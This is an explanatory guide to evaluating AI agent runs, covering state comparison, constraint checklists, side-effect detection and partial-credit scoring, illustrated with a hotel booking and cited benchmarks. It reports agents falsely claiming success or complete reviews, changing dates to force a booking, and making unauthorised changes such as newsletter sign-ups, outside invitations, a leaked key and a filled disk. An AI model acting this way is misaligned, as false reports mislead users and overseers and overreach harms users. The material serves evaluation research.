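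A program compares snapshots from before and after the run, then pairs the actual changes with the expected ones so that they match as closely as possible overall. It requires exact matches for identifiers and numbers, measures the overlap in free text, and compares dates and times as such. The resulting score, Entity F1, combines precision $P$, here the share of actual changes that match expected ones, with recall $R$, the share of expected changes that the agent made:

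$$\text{Entity F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the Lisbon reservation had six of seven fields right, and the calendar entry had the right title but the wrong start and end dates. The two records would score 0.86 and 0.33, for an Entity F1 of about 0.60. However, the benchmark sets the score to zero if the agent changes any table that should stay untouched, so the newsletter could reduce the 0.60 to zero.

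Three experts in tool-calling agents also reviewed the differences. They independently judged the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations, without seeing the model judge's verdicts. For each run, they had the completion criteria, the trajectory and the list of database differences. They traced the cause of each difference in the trajectory and decided whether it violated the criteria. They also checked whether the agent had satisfied each of the user's requests.

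On average, two raters agreed on 89.3% of runs. The majority of raters passed 44 of the 100 runs, and at that rate two people guessing independently would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Experts can therefore interpret a list of differences fairly consistently, but the study didn't test whether they would have found the differences themselves, because all three received the same list and no comparison group worked without it.

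The raters' judgment matters because a small difference in the records can be a serious failure. Ma and colleagues found that, among runs with an Entity F1 of at least 0.8, 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's still failed the full assessment by a model judge. In most of these failed runs, the agent had performed the main action but had got a detail wrong, missed an instruction or made an extra change, such as booking the right hotel with the wrong cancellation terms. Other differences from the reference are harmless, such as a calendar entry titled "Lisbon hotel" instead of "Hotel in Lisbon".

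The trajectory can also explain a wrong value that looks arbitrary in the database. In about half the failures of the four strong models that the researchers analysed, the agent followed the right procedure but misread an image. The database difference would show a wrong name or amount, and a rater could then find the misread image in the trajectory.

### Conditions for a sound comparison

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues sets three conditions for matching states, which apply equally to a rater's list and a script. One is that the reference must include every end state that a successful run could reach. If an agent's task is to attack a test website, for example, the check should cover every possible outcome of a successful attack. For the Lisbon task, this means writing down the user's requirements and accepting any room that meets them, instead of naming one hotel.

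The comparison must also include state that should not change. Zhu and colleagues give the example of checking unchanged files as well as changed ones, which reveals whether the agent acted outside its task. In the hotel case, a rater would check the user's other reservations and the rest of the team calendar. Examining every record is rarely practical, so the rater has to decide which ones the agent could plausibly have reached.

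Finally, the expected state must be complex enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to produce it. If the check only requires a new reservation to exist, an agent would pass by booking a room in Porto when the user wanted a different city. Some τ-bench tasks don't meet this requirement because an agent can pass them by doing nothing, so a rater also has to read the conversation.

Even a careful specification can be wrong. Ma and colleagues tested their draft tasks with an agent that had been told which changes to make, then had experts review the results. Of the 300 drafts that reached this stage, they corrected about 50 and discarded 42. The most common correction was to add a record that the task needed but the starting state lacked. For instance, an agent can't move a meeting that isn't in the calendar.

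### What a screenshot cannot prove

A screenshot shows what the browser displayed at one moment. Dong and colleagues point out that the same action on a website can have different consequences depending on who is logged in, what happened earlier in the session, updates that finish later and changes made by other services. A confirmation page for the Lisbon room could therefore be genuine and still mislead a rater in several ways:

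- **Delayed processing.** The page may appear when the site receives the request, before the hotel accepts the booking or the bank approves the payment.
- **Hidden fields.** The page may omit the cancellation terms, and a calendar view may hide the time zone in which the application stored the entry.
- **Another account.** The agent may have added the stay to the user's personal calendar, which looks the same on screen but which colleagues can't see.
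- **Later reversal.** The hotel may cancel an overbooked room, synchronisation with another device may overwrite the calendar entry, or the agent may undo its own work several steps later.

Desktop tasks have a similar problem because later steps can depend on changes that are no longer visible. For example, an agent may copy information from a web page into a file and then use it in another application. Dong and colleagues could not reach a verdict on a few of the runs in their audit, even with screenshots, actions and written reasons for every step.

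Screenshots are more reliable evidence of failure than of success. An error message after the final click, or a calendar that clearly shows the wrong date, may be enough to fail a run. To pass a run, the rater usually needs to see the record itself, after any pending steps should have finished.

### Checking runs on live sites

Raters can rarely query a live site's database, but they can look for records that the agent didn't write. For the hotel booking, these include the reservation list in the user's account, the hotel's confirmation email and the charge on the user's card. The reservation list comes from the same site as the confirmation page, so both may contain the same error. The email and the charge are more independent, although raters can't check the cancellation terms from the charge alone. To check whether the entry is really in the team calendar, raters could use a colleague's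 login.

Researchers can make the agent's changes easier to check by setting up test accounts and mailboxes before the run, so that raters can log in without seeing anyone's private correspondence. They can also save the responses that the site sends during the run. A response to a booking request may contain a reservation number, a status such as "pending" or a rate code that the page never displays.

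One person should collect this evidence soon after the run and save it for the other raters. A second check a day or two later can catch a booking that the hotel rejected or a charge that the bank reversed. If the two checks differ, the rater needs to find out why before blaming the agent, because the user or a colleague may have edited the record.

Some checks alter the state they are meant to examine. To find out whether the Lisbon booking can be cancelled, the rater can read the reservation's terms or ask the hotel instead of trying to cancel it. Even opening an email marks it as read, and logging in may end another session or trigger a security alert. Raters should start with what they can read without changing anything, and save the evidence before trying anything riskier. In a sandbox, they can copy the final state and test the cancellation on the copy.

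If the remaining evidence can't settle the question, "unclear" is a more accurate verdict than a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues allowed this verdict in their audit. Researchers can also use the number of unclear runs to judge whether they need to record more evidence next time.

### When the agent reports success

An agent can leave a task unfinished without falsely reporting that it finished. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent left the cereal in the cart and claimed only to have found it. The false statement that the cereal had been purchased came from a model judge that Lù and colleagues tested.

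Comparing the account before and after the task quickly shows a new item in the cart but no new order in the order history. A rater who checked only whether the agent had chosen the right product could easily overlook the missing order, because the choice was correct.

In other runs, the agent claims to have done something it hasn't. Lù and colleagues describe a WorkArena++ run in which the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. In one of his examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

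To measure how common this is, Advani analysed 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight model families. The benchmark marked 1,730 of them as failures. He then sorted the agents' closing messages by text patterns, such as "successfully" for claims of success and "I cannot" for admissions of failure.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
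| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. A false claim of success appeared in 616 failed runs, which is 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But a customer doesn't know in advance which runs have failed. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of success claims would be false in the airline domain and 12% in retail.

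These figures are approximate. Human labels matched the text patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures, but a pattern can't establish whether the action described in the message took place. An agent might truthfully report a refund and fail the task because of a mistake elsewhere. The benchmark's goal state may also be wrong, which would make a true claim look false.

The low rate of false successes in telecoms suggests that independent verification may help. In that domain, the simulated customer can also check the state, whereas in the other two only the agent can change it. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the comparison includes only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

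He found a much higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Some of its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so he didn't need to interpret their language. The agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. This figure excludes agents that always reported success and runs that recorded no status, so it applies only to a selected group of failures. The runs also used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

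The AppWorld runs also suggest a quick check for raters. In many false successes, the agent mostly requested information and then claimed to have completed the task. If a task requires a change and the trajectory contains no action that could have made it, the claim is almost certainly false. Finding such an action is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the action may have failed or changed the wrong record.

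An agent's own reports are also unreliable because the agent may omit them. In one configuration described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a task could continue only when the agent wrote the required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The paper concludes that these reports are useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the sole authority on a task's state when software can determine that state from trusted events.

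Some tasks leave no outside record that could confirm the agent's claim. If a user asks an agent to review every file in a folder, the files look the same whether or not the agent opened them, so the evidence has to come from the trajectory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five such tasks, including a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its helper agents.

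Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. A program measured which files the agents had read, and a model judge classified their reports. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. All the files fit within each model's input limit, so lack of space doesn't explain why some went unread.

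Training against false claims has not eliminated them. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing false claims in an earlier model, o3, by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The researchers also planted defects in the files to see what users would miss by believing these reports. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that reported their reviews were incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew that some files still needed checking.

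## Checking constraints and side effects

Comparing records shows a rater what changed. To judge the changes, the rater also needs to know the constraints, which are the conditions that the result or the method must meet. Users often put several constraints in one sentence, and a rater who judges the sentence as a whole can easily miss one. Raters are less likely to do so if they turn the instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions before opening the run.

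### From an instruction to a list of questions

The Lisbon request yields seven requirements, and the run meets five of them.

| Requirement | Question for the rater | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Does the user have a hotel reservation in Lisbon? | Yes |
| Dates | Does it run from 12 to 14 March? | Yes |
| Guests | Is it for two adults? | Yes |
| Price | Is the total, with taxes and fees, at most €300? | Yes |
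| Breakfast | Does the rate include breakfast for both guests? | Yes |
| Refundable rate | Can the user cancel and get the money back? | No |
| Calendar entry | Does the team calendar show the stay on the right dates? | No |

Writing the questions shows where the request is ambiguous. "Refundable" could mean free cancellation until the day of arrival, or only for the first 24 hours. The difference doesn't matter here because the agent chose a nonrefundable rate, but two raters who hadn't agreed on a meaning could judge another run differently.

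WebJudge, a model judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, also begins by listing a task's "key points". It then picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the run satisfied every point. Its instructions prohibit inferring requirements that the task doesn't state. This rule helps keep the lists consistent, but it leaves out any requirements that users take for granted.

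WebJudge also has strict rules about search filters. If a task asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the limit at $25, the run fails. This is reasonable when the user wants the whole list, because the narrower filter hides some of it. It would be too strict for the hotel task, where an agent that searched only below €250 could still book a room that met every condition. A rater should check the filter when the user asked for a list, and the reservation when the user asked for a booking.

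### Conditions beyond the result

All seven hotel requirements concern the result. A user can also restrict the method, such as by telling the agent to use only one booking site or to ask before paying. The reservation looks the same whether or not the agent asked, so the rater has to check the trajectory. Xue and colleagues, for example, told agents not to use Google Search so that they could test how well the agents navigated the sites themselves.

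Standing policies apply to every task, whether or not the user mentions them. If an employer requires approval for any payment above €250, a €288 booking made without it would break policy even though it meets the user's price limit. The rater needs a copy of the policy to notice this. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives an organisation's policies priority over the user's general preferences, which in turn take priority over the instructions for the current task. In one of its examples, a user asks for a public code repository, but company policy requires new repositories to be private. The agent should make the repository private, but a rater who worked only from the user's request would wrongly fail it.

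Permissions are especially easy to leave vague. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents given incomplete instructions, found that agents complied less with unclear constraints and seldom asked about them. It recommends that users distinguish permission to read a report from permission to open the underlying records or change the system they came from. Users should also specify whether they want the agent to diagnose a problem, propose a change or make the change. Raters need the same distinctions, because an agent that fixes a problem it was only supposed to diagnose has exceeded its task.

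Finally, users have preferences they don't state. These are the hardest conditions to judge, because the rater may not know them either.

### How often agents miss constraints

Xue and colleagues examined the failures of Operator, OpenAI's web agent from early 2025 and the most successful of the six agents they tested. Filter and sorting errors, such as applying the wrong filter or omitting a required one, made up 57.7% of its failures, and navigation errors made up 19.6%. Operator failed about 39% of all tasks, so it made a filter or sorting error in roughly one task in five.

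Operator often missed limits on numbers and times. When a user asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, it searched from 2001 to 2012. When another wanted flights arriving in New York between 8 pm and 11 pm, it failed to set the time slider correctly. Both pages of results would look plausible to a rater who didn't compare the settings with the request. Other agents tended to type all the conditions into a search box, which doesn't guarantee that the results meet them.

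Newer agents still perform the right action with a wrong detail. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on phone tasks that deliberately left some details out. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required operations but made only 69.4% of the choices that depended on the user correctly, and it got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with Operator's, because Operator's users had stated their conditions.

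### Measuring constraints and policies

*TravelPlanner* (2024), an early benchmark in which agents write travel itineraries, made constraints central to its scoring. It checks eight kinds of common-sense condition, such as not inventing hotels or restaurants, and "hard" constraints from the user's request, such as a budget or a ban on flights. It reports each group in two ways. Suppose an agent writes $N$ plans, and plan number $i$ meets $m_i$ of the $n_i$ constraints that apply to it:

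$$\text{micro pass rate} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}$$

$$\text{macro pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of plans with } m_i = n_i}{N}$$

The micro rate is the share of constraints met across all plans, and the macro rate is the share of plans that meet all their constraints. An agent that met each of seven constraints 90% of the time, independently, would have a micro rate of 90% but a macro rate of 48% ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). The benchmark's final pass rate is even stricter, because a plan must meet both the common-sense and the hard constraints. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses these measures.

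A written itinerary can break a budget, but it can't delete a customer's record. ST-WebAgentBench adds policies to tasks in which agents change data, with 375 tasks and 3,057 policy instances in three business applications. The policies require agents to ask before irreversible actions, stay within authorised areas, avoid inventing data, and report errors, among other things. The main measure, completion under policy (CuP), gives credit only if the agent completes the task without breaking any policy:

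$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \, \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{d} V_d^t = 0\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if it didn't, and $V_d^t$ counts its violations of policies in category $d$. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a single violation removes the credit for a task. An agent that refuses every task breaks no policies but still scores zero.

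Three open-source agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but their CuP was 15.0%. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation. CuP fell from 18.2% for tasks with one active policy to 7.1% for those with five or more. Some of that fall is expected because each extra policy is another opportunity to fail. The tasks with more policies may also have been harder.

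CuP doesn't show which rules the agents broke, so Levy and colleagues also report a risk ratio for each category:

$$\text{risk ratio}_d = \frac{\sum_t V_d^t}{\text{number of policies in category } d}$$

Unlike CuP, this ratio includes violations in unfinished runs, which matters because an agent that deletes the wrong record does the same damage whether or not it finishes the task.

### Vague words and conflicting conditions

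Suppose the user had asked for a "highly rated" hotel. One rater might accept a score of 8 out of 10, while another might want a 9, or might distrust a 9 based on a dozen reviews. Under WebJudge's rule for superlatives, an agent asked for the "cheapest" or "highest-rated" item must sort the results, unless the page already shows every available item. But sorting doesn't determine which hotels count as "highly rated". Raters can agree on a range of acceptable interpretations before they see any runs, then pass a hotel that meets any of them.

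Benchmark designers usually remove ambiguity from tasks. Xue and colleagues excluded tasks with several possible interpretations. One task in *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor websites over time, asked for an alert if any message mentioned failures in a payment-processing system. Some messages described problems on the checkout page, which might or might not count, so the designers replaced those messages. Removing ambiguity makes scoring easier, but the benchmark then can't measure how agents handle vague requests from real users.

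Sometimes the agent should ask instead of choosing an interpretation. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking as a violation, even if it guesses correctly. The researchers ran 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 45 ambiguous tasks. The agents acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs, although they had been instructed to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

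Raters also have to judge how an agent handles conflicting conditions. An order of precedence settles a conflict between company policy and a user's request, but not one between two of the user's own conditions. Suppose a user asks for a refundable room with breakfast for no more than €300, and every such room costs more. If the agent books a refundable room for €320 or a non-refundable one for €288, it has decided which condition the user cares about less. The agent does better if it identifies the conflict, presents the options and waits for the user to choose. A rater who treats an unfinished booking as a failure would penalise the agent for doing this.

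### Impossible tasks

Some tasks have no solution, and the right result is to stop and explain why. Before passing a run that ends this way, the rater has to establish that the task was impossible. *HERA* (2026) pairs feasible tasks with infeasible versions of the same request. For the infeasible version, it identifies what prevents completion and checks whether any other permitted approach would work, rather than accepting a model's failure as proof. For the feasible version, it runs a reference solution to show that the task was possible before the environment was changed.

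*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses a more automated method to create impossible tasks. It runs several agents on a task, identifies the tools that every successful run used, and removes them. The task may still be possible if those runs missed a route that needs only the remaining tools, so a rater shouldn't fail an unexpected success just because the task is labeled infeasible.

Agents often don't stop when they should. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invent page elements, fill in the wrong fields, skip steps they can't complete, or report success too early, even when the page clearly conflicts with the instruction. If a hotel has no suitable rooms, for example, an agent might enter different dates to make the booking form work and get a real confirmation for a stay the user hadn't requested.

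Agents also make the opposite mistake. In the Pittsburgh run, the agent declared a task impossible when the answer was on its screen. A message that no results exist therefore needs checking too. Under WebJudge's rules, an empty result is acceptable if the agent searched correctly, since the site may have no matches. If the agent set the wrong dates or too low a price limit, the empty page is evidence of the agent's mistake.

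### Preferences the user did not state

When a request leaves something out, a rater can ask who could have supplied it. *JarvisBench* (2026) separates decisions that belong to the user, such as a preference or an authorisation, from facts that an agent should look up. An agent shouldn't have to ask how much a room costs, but it may need to ask whether the user would accept one outside the city centre.

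Some unstated conditions are matters of ordinary care that anyone can judge. *SEAM* (2026) tests everyday hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, that an agent can spot only by combining two harmless-looking facts. It uses hazards that a careful human assistant would recognise. If an agent orders a dessert with nuts for a guest whose contact entry mentions a nut allergy, the rater can tell that the choice was wrong without consulting the user.

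Personal tastes and plans are harder. In iPrefBench, the agent receives a history of 3,051 events from one invented user's life and can question a simulation of that user. If the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the history shows which restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of guests. Ning and colleagues label each missing detail as inferable from the history or available only by asking.

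This lets them judge the agent's questions as well as the result. Some details are available only by asking. Recall is the share of these details that the agent obtained, and precision is the share of its questions that obtained a new one. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at about 44%. Precision ranged from 60% to 77% across the seven agents, so even the few questions they asked were often unnecessary.

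In some failures the agent noticed the gap and guessed. In others it never noticed the choice, as when it booked a round trip and kept the app's pre-filled dates. The designers had tried to choose correct values that differed from the defaults, so that an agent couldn't pass by leaving the form alone. Real runs lack that safeguard. If a default happens to suit the user, the final state won't show raters that the agent never considered the choice.

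When Ning and colleagues told agents to ask clarifying questions in a separate phase before the task, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8% and its recall from 25.7% to 85.0%. But its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, which means more than half of its questions were redundant or irrelevant. A user might reasonably prefer an occasional wrong guess to that many questions, at least for choices that are easy to reverse.

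*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could apply preferences they had to infer from browsing histories, without being able to ask the user. It scored the plain request and the preference separately. For "find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", finding a suitable book page meets the plain request, and choosing the right genre meets the preference. Without the history, GPT-5.4-mini met the plain request in 80% of single-site tasks but applied the right preference in only 8%. A rater who also lacked the history would have no reason to fail most of those runs.

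Whether anyone but the user can judge such choices depends on what the rater knows. On a sample of 100 iPrefBench runs, a model judge given the user's hidden profile agreed with human labels on 95.7% of the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This is good evidence that a judge can compare a choice with a known answer, but much weaker evidence about real people, because the designers had decided what the invented user wanted. They also revised the history where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Yang and colleagues likewise generated browsing sessions around a fixed preference, and acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out preferences that change or coexist.

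A real user's past choices may not show what they want now. Someone who always books cheap hotels for work may want a better one for an anniversary. An outside rater can still judge whether the history supported the agent's choice and whether the agent should have asked the user first. But only the user can confirm that the choice was right, and that answer may change once they see the alternatives.

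### Looking for side effects

A rater knows from each constraint where to look. Side effects, which are changes the agent made that the task didn't call for, can't all be listed in advance because they could be in any record the agent was able to reach. For example, the requirements for a hotel booking might mention newsletter sign-ups, but a rater who checked only those requirements would still miss a deleted calendar entry or a message to the user's colleagues.

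The rater therefore has to search for side effects. One practical way is to go through the trajectory and mark every action that could have changed something, such as submitting a form, sending a message or saving a setting. For each action, the rater checks which part of the request authorised it, then compares the affected records before and after the run. Forms need particular care because one click can submit several choices. In the Lisbon run, the user authorised the payment but not the newsletter sign-up on the same page.

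Model judges have done badly at detecting side effects. Lù and colleagues asked model judges the same question they had asked their experts. When the judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a run, the experts agreed only 7.2% of the time. The rate was at most 7.7% with GPT-4o, and the best judge, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 14.1%.

Side effects were rare in these runs, which accounts for much of the low precision. The published recall figures imply that the experts flagged 72 of the 1,106 test runs, so a judge that flagged runs at random would have a precision of about 6.5%. The GPT-4o mini judge was hardly better, catching 51 of the 72 but flagging around 700 runs in total. The best Claude judge flagged roughly 230 runs and missed 40 of the 72, so human raters who reviewed only the runs it flagged would miss more than half of the cases.

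The judges saw the agent's actions, its reasons and the final page, but not the pages in between, where a ticked newsletter box would appear. The experts' labels may also be less reliable for side effects than for success. Lù and colleagues measured agreement between raters only on success, and the question about side effects covered any unnecessary action that "could lead to" one, which raters could easily interpret differently.

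*Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids much of this difficulty by listing in advance every change that the task authorises, including minor bookkeeping. Any other change counts as unauthorised. A program extracts the agent's changes from its tool calls, so neither a person nor a model has to find the unauthorised ones. A separate check determines whether the agent achieved the goal. The tasks contain four kinds of trap.

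| Trap | Request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Forwarding one of two matching emails without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
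| Cascade | Move a review meeting to 11 am | Sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% contained an unauthorised change. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% did, but this includes runs on ambiguous tasks, where the benchmark sets no goal and automatically counts it as met. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised change (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). This is a fairer estimate of how often checking only the goal would pass a run with a side effect, at least on tasks designed to induce side effects.

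Success rates were a poor guide to these errors. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

This approach is easiest to apply in a closed environment, where the program can record every change. On a live site, one click may trigger changes that don't appear in any log the rater can see. People also have to decide where the boundary lies. Some companies would welcome a comment on the internal ticket, and the benchmark's boundary is meant as a default that others can adjust. The method records whether people outside the workspace could see an unauthorised change, which happened in 7.6% of runs, but not how much harm the change did. A misdirected reply could be a minor embarrassment or a serious leak, depending on what the email contained.

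## Scoring partial success

The Lisbon run met five of the user's seven requirements and added a newsletter subscription that nobody had asked for. A rater could score this run anywhere from 0 to more than 0.7, depending on the scoring rule.

### Common scoring rules

Suppose a task has $n$ requirements, and let $b_j$ be 1 if the run meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. All-or-nothing scoring multiplies these values, so a single failure gives zero. Equal credit averages them. A weighted rubric gives each requirement a weight $w_j$ according to its importance:

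$$S_{\text{all}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} b_j \qquad S_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j \qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j b_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The hotel run scores 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 5/7, or 0.71, with equal credit. For a weighted score, suppose the booking, the dates and the refundable rate are worth three points each, the guests and the price two each, and breakfast and the calendar entry one each. The run then scores 11 of 15 points, or 0.73. If the refundable rate were worth ten points, the score would fall to 0.50. A rater can't determine the right weight from the run alone, because it depends on how likely the user is to cancel.

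*TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates work at a small company, combines the all-or-nothing score with the share of points earned across a task's checkpoints:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

$S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise. The designers wanted to reward progress while giving agents a strong incentive to finish. With one point per requirement, the hotel run scores $0.5 \times 5/7 \approx 0.36$. An unfinished run always scores below 0.5, and meeting the last of the seven requirements raises the score from 0.43 to 1.

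A threshold turns a graded score into a pass or a fail. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if it earns at least 60% of the available score. If each requirement earned equal credit, the hotel run would pass. This threshold treats the requirements as interchangeable, so booking a non-refundable room would pass just as booking a refundable room without breakfast would.

Designers can prevent this by marking some requirements as essential. If a run fails any of them, its score can't exceed a cap $c$:

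$$S_{\text{capped}} = \min(S_{\text{weighted}},\, c)$$

| Rule | Score of the hotel run |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 |
| Equal credit | 0.71 |
| Weighted, refundable rate worth 3 points | 0.73 |
| Weighted, refundable rate worth 10 points | 0.50 |
| Half for progress, half for completion | 0.36 |
| Pass at 60% of equal credit | Pass |
| Refundable rate essential, cap of 0.25 | 0.25 |

None of these scores reflects the newsletter, because it isn't among the seven requirements. Adding an eighth requirement, that nothing else should change, would lower the equal-credit score to 5/8, or 0.63, which is still above the 60% threshold.

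### Trees and prerequisites

A flat list of requirements does not show how they relate to each other. Some designers therefore arrange them as a tree, as in Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for agents that search the web. The leaves are individual criteria, and each branch combines the scores of the criteria below it.

The hotel task would have one branch for the reservation and another for the calendar. The agent met five of the six reservation requirements (0.83) and failed the only calendar requirement (0), so the average of the two branches is 0.42. The verdicts are the same as in the flat list, but the calendar entry now counts for half of the score instead of one seventh. A designer who groups requirements for tidiness can change their weights without intending to. If the designer also marked the refundable rate as essential to the reservation, both that branch and the whole score would fall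 to zero.

Requirements can also depend on each other. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) links the criteria for each of 300 web tasks in a graph that records which are prerequisites for others. A run that fails a prerequisite also fails every criterion that depends on it. The partial score is the share of criteria that pass, as with equal credit. In the hotel task, the reservation would be a prerequisite for the dates, price and other booking conditions, so an agent that found a suitable room for €288 but never booked it would get no credit for the price.

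Designers still have to notice which criteria need a prerequisite. In one run, an agent that had to email Leon Green sent the message to the wrong address. It failed the recipient criterion but passed the content criterion. Most people would give no credit for a well-written email to the wrong person, and making the correct recipient a prerequisite would remove the credit for content.

Too many prerequisites can also be unfair. Some criteria in WebArena-Pro require a specific action, such as typing a particular name for a new file. An agent that prepared the file elsewhere and uploaded it would skip that action but produce the same result. If later criteria depended on the action, the agent would lose credit for those too. Kerboua and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model judge recheck most criteria that a script rejects, since the judge can recognise an unexpected solution.

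A low score on a task with fewer than three checkpoints may not show whether the agent failed to find the data, calculated the wrong figure or didn't deliver the result. Tasks in TheAgentCompany often had that few, so *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses three to five per task.

### The case for partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring discards a lot of information about failed runs. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds four of the five reviews it has to list. It scores zero, the same as an agent that never opened the page.

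Partial scoring matters most for long tasks and weak agents, because so few runs succeed completely. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One, an expense claim, requires the agent to collect receipts from email, check them against bank records and respond to a message that arrives partway through. The benchmark scores the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of the tasks and MiniMax M3 completed 4.6%, but that difference is only four tasks and could easily be chance. Their partial scores, 41.5% and 22.3%, show much more clearly which agent got further.

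Partial scores can also show developers improvements that a count of completed tasks would miss, such as an agent's score on a task rising from 0.2 to 0.8. In the WebArena-Pro results, 375 of 633 failed runs by the five strongest agent configurations received some partial credit, which a simple pass rate would not record.

### The case against it

A partly completed task may be useless to the user. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) describes a phone agent that had to place a restaurant order and then post a message for colleagues. It found the restaurant, added an item and reached the checkout, then spent its remaining steps on a payment confirmation it couldn't operate. It scored 0.20 without placing the order or posting the message. The benchmark's main measure is the pass rate, which counts this run as a failure.

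The value of unfinished work depends on how much work it saves the person who takes over. In one WebArena-Pro run, an agent gathered the details for a sales order and filled in the form but ran out of steps before saving it. A colleague can finish the job with one click if the form is still open, but the work may be lost if the session has closed. A checkpoint for filling in the form gives the same credit in both cases.

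Partial work can also leave the user worse off than no work. The hotel run scores 0.71 with equal credit, while an agent that did nothing scores zero. But a user whose plans may change might rather have no reservation than have spent €288 on a room they can't cancel. None of the rules above can score the hotel run below doing nothing, because their lowest score is zero. A rubric would need to deduct points for harm or report it separately.

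*OSWorld 2.0* covers harmful side effects in separate safety reports. In one case, an agent pushed a code repository to GitLab, but the repository included a file that exposed a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. A rater who counted only completed checkpoints would see useful progress in both runs.

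These objections apply mainly to using partial credit as a measure of usefulness. Developers can still use partial credit to find out how far an agent got, provided they also report how often it finished the task.

### Two scores for the same runs

Researchers can report both measures easily because they calculate them from the same task scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents exploring new environments, gives the formulas it used for OSWorld 2.0. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and there are $N$ tasks, then:

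$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$$

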